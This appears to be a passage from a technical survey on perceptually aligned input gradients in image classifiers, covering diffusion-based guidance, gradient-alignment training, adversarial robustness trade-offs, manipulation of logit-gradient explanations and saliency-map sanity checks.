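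A classifier's decision depends only on the differences between its class scores, so a network can also learn the diffusion score very well and still be easy to fool with small perturbations. EGC, a 2023 model by Guo and colleagues, is a single network that classifies images and learns the diffusion score. In the comparison by Yin and colleagues, it reached 78.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet and a Fréchet Inception Distance of 6.05, but only 13.6 per cent accuracy under attack. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a worse distance, 15.1, but reached 40.0 per cent accuracy under attack.

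### Guiding generation and building counterfactual images

A diffusion model without class labels can still generate a chosen class if a classifier supplies the missing part of the score. By Bayes' rule,

$$\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y)=\nabla_x\log p(x)+\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x).$$

The diffusion model provides the first term, and the gradient of the classifier's log-probability provides the second. The sum is correct only if the classifier's gradient is close to the ideal one, and accurate class probabilities do not guarantee this. With an ordinary classifier, the added term can raise the class probability through an adversarial pattern without changing the visible object.

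This matters for visual counterfactual explanations, which show how a photograph would have to change for a classifier to decide differently. According to Yin and colleagues, the early methods worked only for robust classifiers, because an ordinary classifier's gradients produce noise instead of a visible change. In 2022, Augustin and colleagues extended the approach to any classifier by adding a diffusion model, which keeps the picture realistic, and a robust classifier, whose gradient has visible structure. Their method projects the robust gradient onto a cone around the studied classifier's gradient, so the angle between the two cannot exceed a set value.

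The resulting pictures look realistic mainly because of the diffusion model and the robust classifier. Two ordinary classifiers that rely on different patterns could therefore lead to similar counterfactual pictures, so a natural-looking change is weak evidence about which features the studied classifier uses.

Yin and colleagues change a photograph by following the gradient of a classifier's joint energy, up to a set distance. The classifier is trained with Dual Adversarial Training, and the method needs no other network. In one example, the classifier labeled a CIFAR-10 photograph of a deer as a bird with probability 0.72. A change of length 1 toward "deer" raised the probability of "deer" from 0.09 to 0.70, and a change of length 3 raised it to 0.99. A change of length 3 toward "bird" made the picture look like a bird, and the probability of "bird" rounded to 1.

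They compared these pictures with those of RATIO, a 2020 method that trains a classifier to be robust on its own data and to have low confidence on unrelated pictures. RATIO needed changes of length 8 to reach an average probability of about 0.89 for the target class, and its pictures had a Fréchet Inception Distance of 43.18 from real images of that class. The dual classifier reached a similar probability with changes of length 4, and its pictures had a distance of 25.53. Both classifiers are robust, so the comparison supports the view that training the energy improves the gradients between classes beyond what robustness alone provides.

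## Does forcing gradients to align make a classifier more robust or more accurate?

The methods described so far train a classifier for stability or for a realistic density, and aligned gradients are a by-product. To test whether alignment itself helps, researchers have to train the classifier directly for aligned gradients, then measure its accuracy with and without an attack.

### Why direction might matter

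Let $m(x)=z_i(x)-z_j(x)$ be the lead of the predicted class $i$ over a rival class $j$, and let $g$ be the input gradient of this lead. The distance from an image to the decision boundary is then roughly

$$\frac{m(x)}{\|g\|}.$$

This ratio does not depend on the direction of $g$, so turning the gradient toward the data makes a classifier more robust to small perturbations only if the lead also grows relative to the gradient's length.

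Suppose the data lie on the $x_1$ axis, the lead is 1 and the gradient is $(1,5)$. The distance to the decision boundary is then about 0.20. Removing the normal part of the gradient leaves $(1,0)$ and raises the distance to 1. But a network could also reach a high tangent fraction by increasing the tangent part to 25, which would reduce the distance to 0.04 at the same lead.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, identified a case in which the direction alone determines the distance. A linear classifier with no added constant has $m(x)=w^\top x$ and the gradient $w$, so its distance to the boundary is

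$$\frac{|w^\top x|}{\|w\|}=\|x\|\,|\cos\angle(x,w)|.$$

The alignment measures how closely the gradient follows the image itself, which is only one of the directions along the data manifold. Making $w$ longer does not change the alignment, because the lead grows by the same factor.

The ratio $m/\|g\|$ also equals the alignment for ReLU networks without bias terms, the constants that layers add to their outputs. In such a network, doubling every pixel value doubles every logit, which implies $m(x)=g^\top x$. With bias terms, the lead has an additional part $\beta$, and Etmann and colleagues obtain only an upper bound:

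$$\frac{m(x)}{\|g\|}\le\frac{|g^\top x|}{\|g\|}+\frac{|\beta|}{\|g\|}.$$

So a network can be aligned but still fragile. For example, if $\|g\|=1$, $g^\top x=5$ and $\beta=-4.9$, the alignment is 5 but the distance to the boundary is only 0.1.

They tested the link on networks trained with gradient penalties of different strengths. Across ImageNet networks, median alignment rose with median distance to the decision boundary. It also rose across MNIST networks, but levelled off among the most robust ones. Within a single MNIST network, images with better-aligned gradients were further from the boundary, but within a single ImageNet network the two had no visible correlation. The theory therefore describes differences between ImageNet networks but does not predict which images a given one will get wrong under attack.

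All of these networks were made robust by penalizing gradient length, so we cannot conclude from this experiment that alignment causes robustness. Etmann and colleagues suggested training for alignment directly with the penalty $\|x\|^2\|g\|^2-(g^\top x)^2$, where $x$ is the input and $g$ is here the gradient of a logit. They warned that this penalty also shrinks when the gradient gets shorter, which would confound the result.

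*DeepDefense* (2025) pursues a similar idea by aligning the loss gradient more closely with the input, layer by layer. A small perturbation perpendicular to the input then leaves the loss almost unchanged. But a perturbation along the input still changes the loss by the full length of the gradient times the length of the perturbation, so this argument does not cover an attacker who can choose any direction.

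### Training gradients toward a reference

Ganz and colleagues add a loss on the direction of every logit's gradient to the usual cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L(x,y)+\lambda\sum_{c}\left(1-\frac{\nabla_xz_c(x)^\top r(x,c)}{\|\nabla_xz_c(x)\|\,\|r(x,c)\|}\right).$$

Here $r(x,c)$ is a reference gradient for image $x$ and class $c$. The term in brackets is 0 when the logit's gradient points in the same direction as the reference and 2 when it points the opposite way. It does not depend on the gradient's length. Training uses only unperturbed images.

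One way to get references would be to copy the gradients of an adversarially trained network. In an earlier workshop version, *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, they explain why this would be circular: a network that matches a robust one's outputs and gradients at the training images is approximately a copy of it. They tried it only to get an upper limit. For the actual test, they used four references that involve no robust network:

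- One image: the vector from $x$ to a single, arbitrarily chosen training image of class $c$.
- Class mean: the vector from $x$ to the average of all training images of class $c$.
- Nearest neighbour: the vector from $x$ to the closest image in a limited sample from class $c$.
- Score-based: the score of class $c$ minus the score of all images, both from a diffusion model.

The score-based reference is the difference between the class-conditional and unconditional scores of a noisy image. By Bayes' rule, this difference equals the gradient of the ideal log-probability of the class given that image. Ganz and colleagues computed it at a medium noise level because the two scores were almost identical at low noise, so their difference meant little to people, and at high noise the difference no longer related to the image.

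Aligning gradients with these references probably conflicts with accurate classification to some extent. If every logit's gradient pointed exactly at one stored image everywhere, the logit would depend only on the distance to that image, and the network would only compare each picture with ten templates. The score-based reference is less crude, but it is ideal for noisy images, while the network classifies clean ones.

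They first tried the nearest-neighbour reference on a toy problem with two classes in alternating clusters along the line $x_2=2x_1$. All the reference vectors run along the line, so training the gradients to align with them also trains the gradients to be tangent to the line. Two small networks, one trained with the extra loss and one without, classified every test point correctly. Under an attack with perturbations of length up to 15, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to zero and the aligned network's to 75.5 per cent. Neighbouring clusters are about 45 apart, so a classifier with its boundary halfway between them would withstand almost every such attack.

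The ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10 use AutoAttack, with perturbations limited to either a total length of 0.5 or a change of $8/255$ per pixel.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, total length limited | Accuracy, each pixel limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |
| One image | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Class mean | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
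| Score-based | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, total length limited | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, each pixel limited | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

Aligning gradients to any of the references made the network far more robust than ordinary training did, but lowered clean accuracy by 12 to 15 points. Adversarial training with the length limit lowered it by 7 points and gave more robustness against the attack it was designed for. A loss on gradients might in principle make them useless to an attacker without making the network harder to fool, but AutoAttack includes attacks that don't need access to the gradients.

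The comparison with adversarial training depends on the dataset and the network. In the next table, robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack with the perturbation's total length limited to 0.5. Adversarial training uses the same limit.

| Images and network | Ordinary, clean | Score-based, clean | Score-based, robust | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.6% | 78.6% | 55.4% | 86.8% | 60.8% |
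| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 80.5% | 81.3% | 57.8% | 72.8% | 43.0% |
| STL, ResNet-18 | 82.6% | 74.8% | 66.0% | 55.0% | 46.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 74.4% | 55.9% | 29.3% | 58.1% | 30.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 61.2% | 57.4% | 25.2% | not reported | not reported |

STL has only 5,000 training images, and adversarial training is known to need a lot of data. The vision transformer is the only network in the table whose clean accuracy improved. Ganz and colleagues suggest that the extra loss prevented overfitting, since a transformer is very flexible and CIFAR-10 is small. They also tested three convolutional VGG networks and an MLP-Mixer, which uses only fully connected layers, on CIFAR-10. The robust accuracy of these networks rose from at most 2.5 per cent to between 36 and 42 per cent, and their clean accuracy fell by 9 to 12 points.

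The aligned ResNet-18 was also more robust to perturbations larger than those used in adversarial training. At a length limit of 1, it kept 30.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 18.8 per cent for the network adversarially trained at 0.5. Adding the alignment loss to adversarial training raised robust accuracy at the training limit by only 0.9 points and lowered clean accuracy from 86.8 to 85.5 per cent. Adding it to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, raised robust accuracy by 2.2 points and clean accuracy from 83.0 to 84.6 per cent.

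### Direction or size?

Ganz and colleagues contrast their loss with penalties on gradient length because it constrains only the gradient's direction. Training with it may still shorten the gradients, since removing the part of a gradient that disagrees with the reference reduces its length. For small perturbations, the gain in robustness has to come from a larger ratio of lead to gradient length. Ganz and colleagues did not measure gradient lengths or compare their networks with others whose gradients were equally long but not aligned.

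Their other controls do not settle the question. With the score-based reference, robust accuracy rose from 0 to 22.5, 48.3, 50.9 and 55.4 per cent as $\lambda$ increased from 0 to 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2, and the synthesised images looked more like their target classes. The same trend could arise if the gradients became shorter relative to the lead as $\lambda$ grew.

The choice of reference seems to matter less than it appears to in the first table, because each method used its own $\lambda$. The ResNet-18 was trained with $\lambda=2$ for the score-based reference and $\lambda=0.5$ for the one-image reference. At $\lambda=0.5$, the score-based network reached 48.3 per cent, barely more than the 46.6 per cent from a single arbitrary image per class. Most of the advantage of the diffusion model's gradients therefore came with a stronger penalty. Training toward references with no recognisable content,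 such as a fixed random pattern for each class, would have been a useful control.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues come closer to separating gradient size from direction, using Swin transformers on ImageNet. Besides the network trained with a penalty on gradient length, they trained one to align its logit gradients with the edges in the image, again with a cosine loss that ignores length. They computed the edge map by adding the squared horizontal and vertical changes in brightness at each pixel. The edge-aligned network reached 76.8 per cent clean accuracy and 35.0 per cent under AutoAttack. Under the same attack, the network with the length penalty reached 51.6 per cent and an adversarially trained one 56.1 per cent.

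They interpret the 35 per cent as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. But the edge map is the same whichever class's logit the loss applies to, so it contains no information about what distinguishes the classes. The robustness must have come from something other than class-specific features in the reference, perhaps just from moving the gradient out of flat regions of the image. Aligning the loss gradient, rather than the logit gradient, with the edges did not give good results.

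They also measured how strongly the size of the logit gradient correlates with the edges, pixel by pixel. The average correlation was $-0.45$ for the ordinary network, 0.56 for both the length-penalised and the adversarially trained networks, and 0.61 for the edge-aligned one. The edge-aligned network was therefore the best aligned by this measure, but it was the least robust of the three robust networks. Penalising length alone produced nearly as much alignment as training for it, but training for alignment produced only about two thirds as much robustness as penalising length.

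### Raising the tangent fraction

Peng and colleagues trained input gradients to lie tangent to the data manifold instead of matching a recognisable reference. They estimated the tangent space at each training image with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and subtracted a multiple of the tangent fraction from the cross-entropy loss, so that training increased both accuracy and alignment. They took a trained face-recognition network, restricted it to 100 people, and fine-tuned it for 30 more passes through the data, saving copies along the way.

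| Network | Tangent fraction | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.175 | 96.53% |
| Aligned, A | 0.253 | 94.92% |
| Aligned, B | 0.339 | 93.75% |
| Aligned, C | 0.406 | 91.80% |

The autoencoder compresses a $64\times64$ colour image to 256 numbers, so a random direction has a tangent fraction of about $\sqrt{256/12288}\approx0.14$. Fine-tuning raised the gradient's tangent fraction from just above this chance level to nearly three times it, but the error rate more than doubled, from 3.5 to 8.2 per cent. The gradient maps also began to show recognisable features. A second architecture had the same trade-off. The moderately aligned networks A and B also leaked more about the people in their training data than the ordinary network did.

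The training objective has a flaw. To save computation, Peng and colleagues used the tangent fraction of the sum of all logit gradients, which they argue is never larger than the average tangent fraction of the individual gradients if these have equal length. But if the manifold is the $x_1$ axis, the gradients $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ each have a tangent fraction of 0.71, while their sum $(2,0)$ has a tangent fraction of 1. The sum also contains any term that all the logits share, which softmax cancels. Training could therefore have increased this fraction partly through changes that do not affect the classifier's decisions, though accuracy fell, so the decisions changed too.

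Forcing gradients to be tangent must reduce accuracy when the ideal gradient is not tangent. In the earlier example, the classes lie on the parallel lines $x_2=+1$ and $x_2=-1$, with thickness 0.1. If $x_1$ is normally distributed with variance 1 in both classes, a linear classifier that uses only $x_2$ is almost always right, and its tangent fraction is 0. Forcing the fraction up to 0.4 makes the classifier give some weight to the useless $x_1$, which lowers its accuracy to 98.7 per cent. At a fraction of 0.9, accuracy is 69 per cent.

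The accuracy may be lower because the faces of different people lie on separate manifolds, like these lines, but there are other possible reasons. The autoencoder may blur details that distinguish one face from another. The aligned networks were also saved at successive points in fine-tuning, so the most aligned ones may have trained the longest, on only about 27 images per person.

### Aligned gradients without much robustness

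*On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, by Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues, shows that a little robustness is enough for gradients to look aligned. They adversarially trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, each with a different limit on how much a pixel could change, then attacked each one with ten steps of projected gradient descent.

| Limit during training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, $4/255$ | Accuracy under attack, $8/255$ |
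|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| $1/255$ | 91.0% | 34.3% | 4.5% |
| $2/255$ | 90.9% | 50.8% | 14.4% |
| $4/255$ | 89.8% | 61.3% | 27.3% |
| $8/255$ | 87.3% | 74.0% | 47.4% |

The ordinary network's gradients looked noisy, while those of all four adversarially trained networks matched the picture well, even for the one trained at $1/255$. Large perturbations turned cats into dogs and frogs into deer for the adversarially trained networks, but only added noise for the ordinary one. The network trained at $1/255$ had recognisable gradients with no loss of clean accuracy, but almost no robustness to an attack of $8/255$. It was still clearly more robust than the ordinary network against $4/255$, so it combined aligned gradients with a little robustness.

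Weak adversarial training also helped on unfamiliar data. A network trained normally on photographs of house numbers recognised 54.0 per cent of handwritten digits, compared with 76.0 per cent after adversarial training at $1/255$ and 69.2 per cent at $8/255$. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the improvement to more interpretable features, but adversarial training changes more than how the gradients look. Training with random noise instead gave 74.7 per cent at $1/255$ and 58.2 per cent at $8/255$.

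It is harder to find a robust network whose gradients are not aligned. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) concludes that strong robustness does not require high gradient alignment, but it defines alignment as the similarity between gradients at successive steps of an attack, a definition that does not involve the data. The parallel lines are a theoretical example if alignment is measured by the tangent fraction, because the classifier that uses only $x_2$ places its boundary as far as possible from both classes. A person might still recognise this classifier's gradient as the difference between the classes.

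Trained image classifiers can have aligned gradients without strong robustness more easily than they can be robust without aligned gradients. Forcing alignment produced some robustness in every network that Ganz and colleagues tested, but much of the gain may come from its effect on gradient length. Ordinary networks are accurate even though their gradients are noisy, and aligning gradients has no consistent effect on accuracy. Weak adversarial training aligns them with almost no loss of accuracy, as the account of three regimes by Srinivas and colleagues would suggest, whereas adding an alignment loss to ordinary training lowered clean accuracy for every network except one small vision transformer.

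## Can classifiers that agree on all real data have different gradients?

Two classifiers can give every real photograph the same class probabilities and still have input gradients that point in unrelated directions. A classifier that never makes a mistake can have a gradient perpendicular to the data manifold at half of the images it classifies. Behaviour on real data therefore only partly determines the gradient. How much it determines depends on which output we differentiate and how far the inputs can be from the manifold.

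### Adding the same function to every logit

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same function $g(x)$ of the image to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged but changes each logit's gradient by $\nabla g(x)$. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that one can give a classifier's logit gradients any structure without changing its decisions.

The classifier that labels two-pixel pictures "bright" or "dark" shows how much this affects the tangent fraction. Real pictures lie on the diagonal $x_1=x_2$, and all gradients below are taken at the mid-grey picture.

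| Function added to both logits | Gradient of the "bright" logit | Its tangent fraction | Gradient of the log-probability of "bright" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $(3,-1)$ | 0.45 | $(1,1)$ |
| $-2x_1+2x_2$ | $(1,1)$ | 1 | $(1,1)$ |
| $10x_1-10x_2$ | $(13,-11)$ | 0.08 | $(1,1)$ |

The three classifiers give identical probabilities for every picture, on or off the diagonal. Their log-probability gradients are also identical. Each is a class's logit gradient minus a weighted average of all the logit gradients, and the weights add up to one, so $\nabla g$ cancels.

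Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, did this to a VGG19 network trained on ImageNet. They summed the activations at the top left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added it to every logit. Then they made heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient of an output with respect to a late layer to mark the important regions of a picture. The heatmaps computed from logits now marked the upper left corner, whether the picture showed a football, a maze or a dog, while those computed from probabilities did not change. More training would not undo the alteration, because the derivative of the loss with respect to the added term is zero.

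Lerma and Lucas suggest that something similar could happen by accident, with two training runs ending in the same probabilities but different logit gradients. Ordinary gradient descent makes a large difference less likely. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to a logit is $p(c\mid x)-1$ for the correct class and $p(c\mid x)$ for the others, so the derivatives sum to zero over all classes. If the last layer computes $z_c=w_c^\top h(x)+b_c$ from features $h(x)$, the updates to the vectors $w_c$ also sum to zero, and the average of the $w_c$ stays at its small random starting value. With two classes and an average of exactly zero, the logit gradient is half the log-odds gradient, so it has the same direction. The argument fails for Adam, the optimiser that Bordt and colleagues used, because Adam rescales the update of each weight separately.

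### Which output did the studies differentiate?

An obvious solution is to differentiate a quantity that the shift cannot affect. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), Lerma and Lucas generally recommend the probability, but its gradient vanishes when the network is nearly certain. So does the gradient of the loss, and Srinivas and Fleuret warn that small random effects of training can dominate it for images the network classifies confidently. The shift cancels in the log-odds between the predicted class and a rival class, and no factor shrinks their gradient, but someone has to choose the rival class.

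*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes the choice as still debated and notes that most methods use logits. It also proves that the Grad-CAM heatmap for a probability is a weighted sum of differences between logit heatmaps:

$$E_c^{\text{post}}=p_c\sum_{k\ne c}p_k\,(E_c^{\text{pre}}-E_k^{\text{pre}}).$$

*Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) applies similar reasoning to networks that output a point on a circle, which a decoder converts to an angle. Moving the point toward or away from the centre does not change the angle, so the method discards the part of the gradient that comes from such movement. For a classifier, the corresponding step would be to subtract the average of all logits before differentiating.

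The main measurements mostly used logits.

| Study | What it measured | Can a shift of all logits change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Bordt and colleagues | Gradient of the predicted class's logit | Yes |
| Anders and colleagues | Gradient of the output before the softmax | Yes |
| Srinivas and colleagues, ImageNet | Gradient of the predicted class's logit | Yes |
| Srinivas and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Sum of the gradients of all logits | Yes |
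| Srinivas and colleagues, tangent and normal noise | Change in the class probabilities | No |
| Tsipras and colleagues | Gradient of the loss | No |

The tangent fractions that Bordt and colleagues found are thus properties of the logits, and the same classifications are compatible with quite different values.

However, the contrast between noisy and structured gradients does not depend on this choice, because Tsipras and colleagues saw it in loss gradients. Peng and colleagues also found very noisy cross-entropy gradients in ordinary networks. They were studying model inversion, an attack that adjusts the input of an image generator until a face-recognition network assigns the generated face to a chosen person. During the attack, the network's confidence rose steadily, but the average tangent fraction stayed only slightly above that of a random vector.

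### Classifiers that differ only off the manifold

Choosing a better output does not help if two classifiers agree on the data manifold and differ around it. Let $f$ be any smooth function on the manifold, such as a log-odds, and choose any normal vector $v$ at each point of the manifold, varying smoothly. Near the manifold, define

$$F(x)=f(\Pi(x))+v(\Pi(x))^\top\big(x-\Pi(x)\big),$$

where $\Pi(x)$ is the nearest point on the manifold. On the manifold itself $x=\Pi(x)$, so the second term is zero and $F=f$. A small tangent step changes $F$ as it changes $f$, while a small normal step $u$ changes it by $v^\top u$. The gradient of $F$ at the data is the tangent gradient of $f$ plus $v$.

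Anders and colleagues prove a version for the whole space by constructing such extensions in small regions and joining them with smooth weights that sum to one everywhere. The data don't constrain $v$, so they don't constrain the tangent fraction either. If the tangent part has length 1, the fraction is 1 when $v=0$ and 0.10 when $v$ has length 10.

They also draw a stronger conclusion about explanations, namely that for any classifier and any target picture, there is another classifier with the same outputs on the manifold and a gradient close to the target. If the gradient and the target are both rescaled so that no entry exceeds 0.5 in absolute value, the mean squared error between them is at most $k/d$, because only $k$ of the $d$ directions are tangent to the manifold. For the small generated digits, this bound is about 0.01.

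Their example of a bank shows how someone could exploit this. A classifier approves loans from the applicant's gender, coded as $1$ for men and $-1$ for women, and income, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its weights are $(0.9,\,0.1)$, so it discriminates heavily against women, and the gradient reveals this. The bank now adds the tax paid, which is always 0.4 times the income. Every applicant then satisfies

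$$0.4\,x_{\text{income}}-x_{\text{tax}}=0,$$

and the bank can add 1,000 times the left side to the log-odds without changing any decision. The weights become $(0.9,\,400.1,\,-1000)$. Gender accounted for 90 per cent of the total size of the weights before the change and for 0.06 per cent after it, although the classifier treats women exactly as before.

Anders and colleagues fine-tuned trained image networks to keep their original outputs while making their explanations look like the number 42. The manipulated gradient maps closely resembled this target on test images not used in the fine-tuning. Accuracy fell from 98.97 to 98.84 per cent on MNIST, from 94.72 to 94.58 on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and from 92.47 to 91.77 on CIFAR-10. The paper summarises the change as about 0.2 per cent, which understates the loss on CIFAR-10. Real networks therefore come close to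 the theorem but do not match it exactly, because the manipulated network's outputs differ slightly from the original's.

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) gives another example, with two forecasting models that agree wherever data occur. One of them has a non-zero derivative with respect to a variable that plays no part in the real process. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and two versions of Integrated Gradients (which averages gradients along a path from a reference input) all gave that variable a non-zero score. The paper counts these scores as errors, which is right if the question is what drives predictions on real data, but they correctly describe the function the model computes.

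### Projecting onto the tangent space

Two classifiers that agree on the manifold have the same derivatives along it. Anders and colleagues therefore propose projecting each gradient onto the tangent space and showing only the projection. In the loan example, the data lie in the plane spanned by $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0.4)$. The original weights $(0.9,\,0.1,\,0)$ and the manipulated weights both project to $(0.9,\,0.086,\,0.034)$, so the discrimination is visible again.

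Anders and colleagues had to estimate the tangent space for images. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, they fitted a 30-dimensional plane to each image's nearest neighbours. For CIFAR-10, they trained an autoencoder for each class because the nearest neighbours were different pictures rather than slight variations of the same one. The whole computation took about 48 hours on four graphics cards. The projected maps of the original and manipulated networks looked similar and were less noisy than the unprojected ones. Anders and colleagues then trained networks to falsify the projected maps directly. This worked much less well, even when they more than doubled the weight on matching the target.

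But the remedy depends heavily on the estimate of the tangent space. Suppose the estimated tax rate in the loan example is 0.42 instead of 0.40. The projection of the honest weights barely changes, but that of the manipulated weights becomes $(0.9,\,-16.9,\,-7.1)$, and gender's share falls to less than 4 per cent. An attacker can make the normal part so large that a small error in the tangent space lets enough of it through to dominate the map. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out more generally that keeping an explanation on the manifold requires an additional model, which must itself be validated.

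The guarantee also requires exact agreement. Srinivas and Fleuret observe that adding a small, fast wave to the loss can change its gradient greatly. For example, adding $0.001\sin(10{,}000\,x_1)$ changes the loss by at most 0.001 but its derivative by up to 10. If $x_1$ runs along the manifold, the projection keeps this error. Averaging the gradient over slightly noisy copies of the picture would remove it.

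Finally, the projection can remove the part of the gradient that distinguishes the classes. If two classes lie on parallel lines, the ideal gradient is perpendicular to both lines, so its projection onto them is zero. The projected gradient is safe from manipulation, but it doesn't show how the classifier separates the classes.

### Perfect accuracy with a perpendicular gradient

All of these mismatches required constructing a second classifier, but Bordt and colleagues prove that a mismatch can also arise in a standard solution to an ordinary classification problem. In two dimensions, their data lie on the outline of a square with corners $(\pm\tfrac12,\,0)$ and $(\pm\tfrac12,\,1)$, slightly rounded to make the curve smooth. The label is the sign of $x_1$, and a narrow strip with $|x_1|<\epsilon$ contains no data. In higher dimensions, the curve follows the edges of a box, with half its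 length parallel to the first axis and half perpendicular to it.

The classifier is a two-layer ReLU network of unlimited width, chosen to have the largest possible margin, meaning that its smallest output in favour of the correct label is as large as the limit on its weights permits. Bordt and colleagues show that two neurons are enough:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\max\!\Big(\frac{x_1+\epsilon}{\sqrt{2(1+\epsilon^2)}},0\Big)-\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\max\!\Big(\frac{-x_1+\epsilon}{\sqrt{2(1+\epsilon^2)}},0\Big).$$

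Only $x_1$ appears, and at every data point the gradient is

$$\nabla f(x)=\Big(\frac{1}{2\sqrt{1+\epsilon^2}},\ 0,\ \dots,\ 0\Big).$$

On the top and bottom of the square, the curve runs along the first axis and the tangent fraction is 1. On the left and right sides, it runs at right angles to that axis and the fraction is 0. Each case covers more than 49 per cent of the data, and the network classifies every point correctly. Bordt and colleagues also trained a two-layer network on this problem and plotted the result as a simulation of the theorem. If the square were instead a rectangle nine times as tall as it is wide, 90 per cent of the data would have a perpendicular gradient.

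The theorem shows that good generalisation alone cannot guarantee tangent gradients, but this does not make the perpendicular gradients a defect. The label never changes along the right side of the square, so a good classifier need not change its output there. Its gradient points directly away from the opposite side, where the other class lies, just as it does for classes on parallel lines. The boundary $x_1=0$ is halfway between the two sides, so no other boundary would protect both better. In an ordinary network, by contrast, the perpendicular gradient left over from the initial weights carries no information about the classes. Both kinds of perpendicular gradient lower the tangent fraction.

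### When the normal part matters

None of this makes normal derivatives meaningless. They determine what a classifier does with inputs slightly off the manifold, and such inputs do occur. Suppose the tax rate in the loan example rises from 0.40 to 0.41. For an applicant with an income of 0.5, the added term is no longer zero but

$$1000\,(0.4\cdot0.5-0.41\cdot0.5)=-5,$$

which cuts the odds of approval to less than a hundredth of their former value. The honest classifier's decisions do not change. An auditor could expose the manipulation by altering the tax figure alone, although the bank could object that no real applicant has such a record.

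That objection is much weaker for photographs, because sensor noise moves each one slightly off the manifold. If two classifiers' log-odds differ by 0.1 on average on pictures whose pixels carry independent noise of standard deviation 0.01, the parts of their gradients normal to the manifold can differ by a vector of length at most about $0.1/0.01=10$. This bound shrinks as the noise grows or the classifiers agree more closely. No such bound applies to the generated digits and reconstructed photographs of Bordt and colleagues, because they lie exactly on the decoder's surface.

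Robust training restricts the normal part more directly. Suppose a two-class network has log-odds of 5 for the correct class and a tangent gradient of length 2, and an attacker can move the picture by up to 0.5. If the normal part is zero, the attack lowers the log-odds to 4 and the loss is 0.02. If the normal part has length 9.8, the whole gradient has length 10, so the attack lowers the log-odds to 0 and the loss is 0.69. The loss on the clean picture is the same in both cases, so clean test accuracy would not reveal the difference, but the adversarial loss would.

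Robust accuracy is a less sensitive test than the loss. The manipulated network still withstands every attack shorter than 0.5, although its tangent fraction has fallen from 1 to 0.2, about the level of a random direction in many image experiments. Networks with the same robust accuracy can therefore differ a great deal in alignment. The limit on the gradient's length is tightest where the classifier is least confident, since a picture with log-odds of 2.5 could withstand the same attacks only if the whole gradient were no longer than 5.

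Robust training does not restrict the softmax shift if its loss depends only on probabilities. Adversarial training, training on noisy pictures and a penalty on the loss gradient all leave $g(x)$ free. Someone could add the corner term of Lerma and Lucas to an adversarially trained network and make its logit gradients useless without changing its accuracy under any attack. A penalty on the logit gradient does restrict the shift. Because of the shift, Srinivas and Fleuret advise against explanations based on logit gradients. For people who use such explanations anyway, they recommend networks trained with a logit-gradient penalty or with score matching.

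They also found the problem in the common form of the pixel-replacement test, which replaces a map's least important pixels and measures the change in the logit. Adding $g(x)$ to all logits changes the test's result but not the classifier's decisions, so they recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead.

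## Do aligned gradients show that a model uses the right features?

A recognisable gradient map suggests that the network has learned what the object looks like. This could mean that it relies on the relevant parts of each picture, that it behaves sensibly on inputs unlike its training data, or that it sorts pictures into the categories people use. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true without the others.

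### Maps that look right whatever the network does

Bordt and colleagues describe an explanation method that ignores the network and displays a random vector from the tangent space at each image. This map has a tangent fraction of 1 and looks orderly, because every tangent vector is a small change from one plausible picture to another. But it would look the same for a trained classifier, an untrained one or one for a different task. They conclude that alignment with the data manifold is at most a necessary condition for a good explanation, and that an explanation must also depend on the network.

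Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests of whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). One replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the maps before and after. The other trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of them, then compares its maps with the original network's. A method whose maps barely change can't explain what the network has learned.

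Plain input gradients passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass and produces much sharper pictures, did not, because its maps stayed the same when the weights were randomized. Multiplying the gradient by the image gave a mixed result. After several blocks of layers were randomized, the map still showed a bird because the photograph was part of the product, but the signs of the map's entries were no longer related to the original ones.

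The input gradients of an untrained network can also trace outlines in an image. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a single convolutional layer whose ReLU outputs are summed. A simple example is a row of dark pixels with value 0.1 followed by bright pixels with value 1, where each unit computes $\max(2x_i-x_{i+1},\,0)$ from two neighbouring pixels. Every unit is active except the one that straddles the edge, where $0.2-1<0$. Away from the ends of the row, the gradient is 1 at every pixel except the two at the edge, where it is $-1$ and 2. The gradient therefore marks the edge, even though the weights were not chosen to detect edges.

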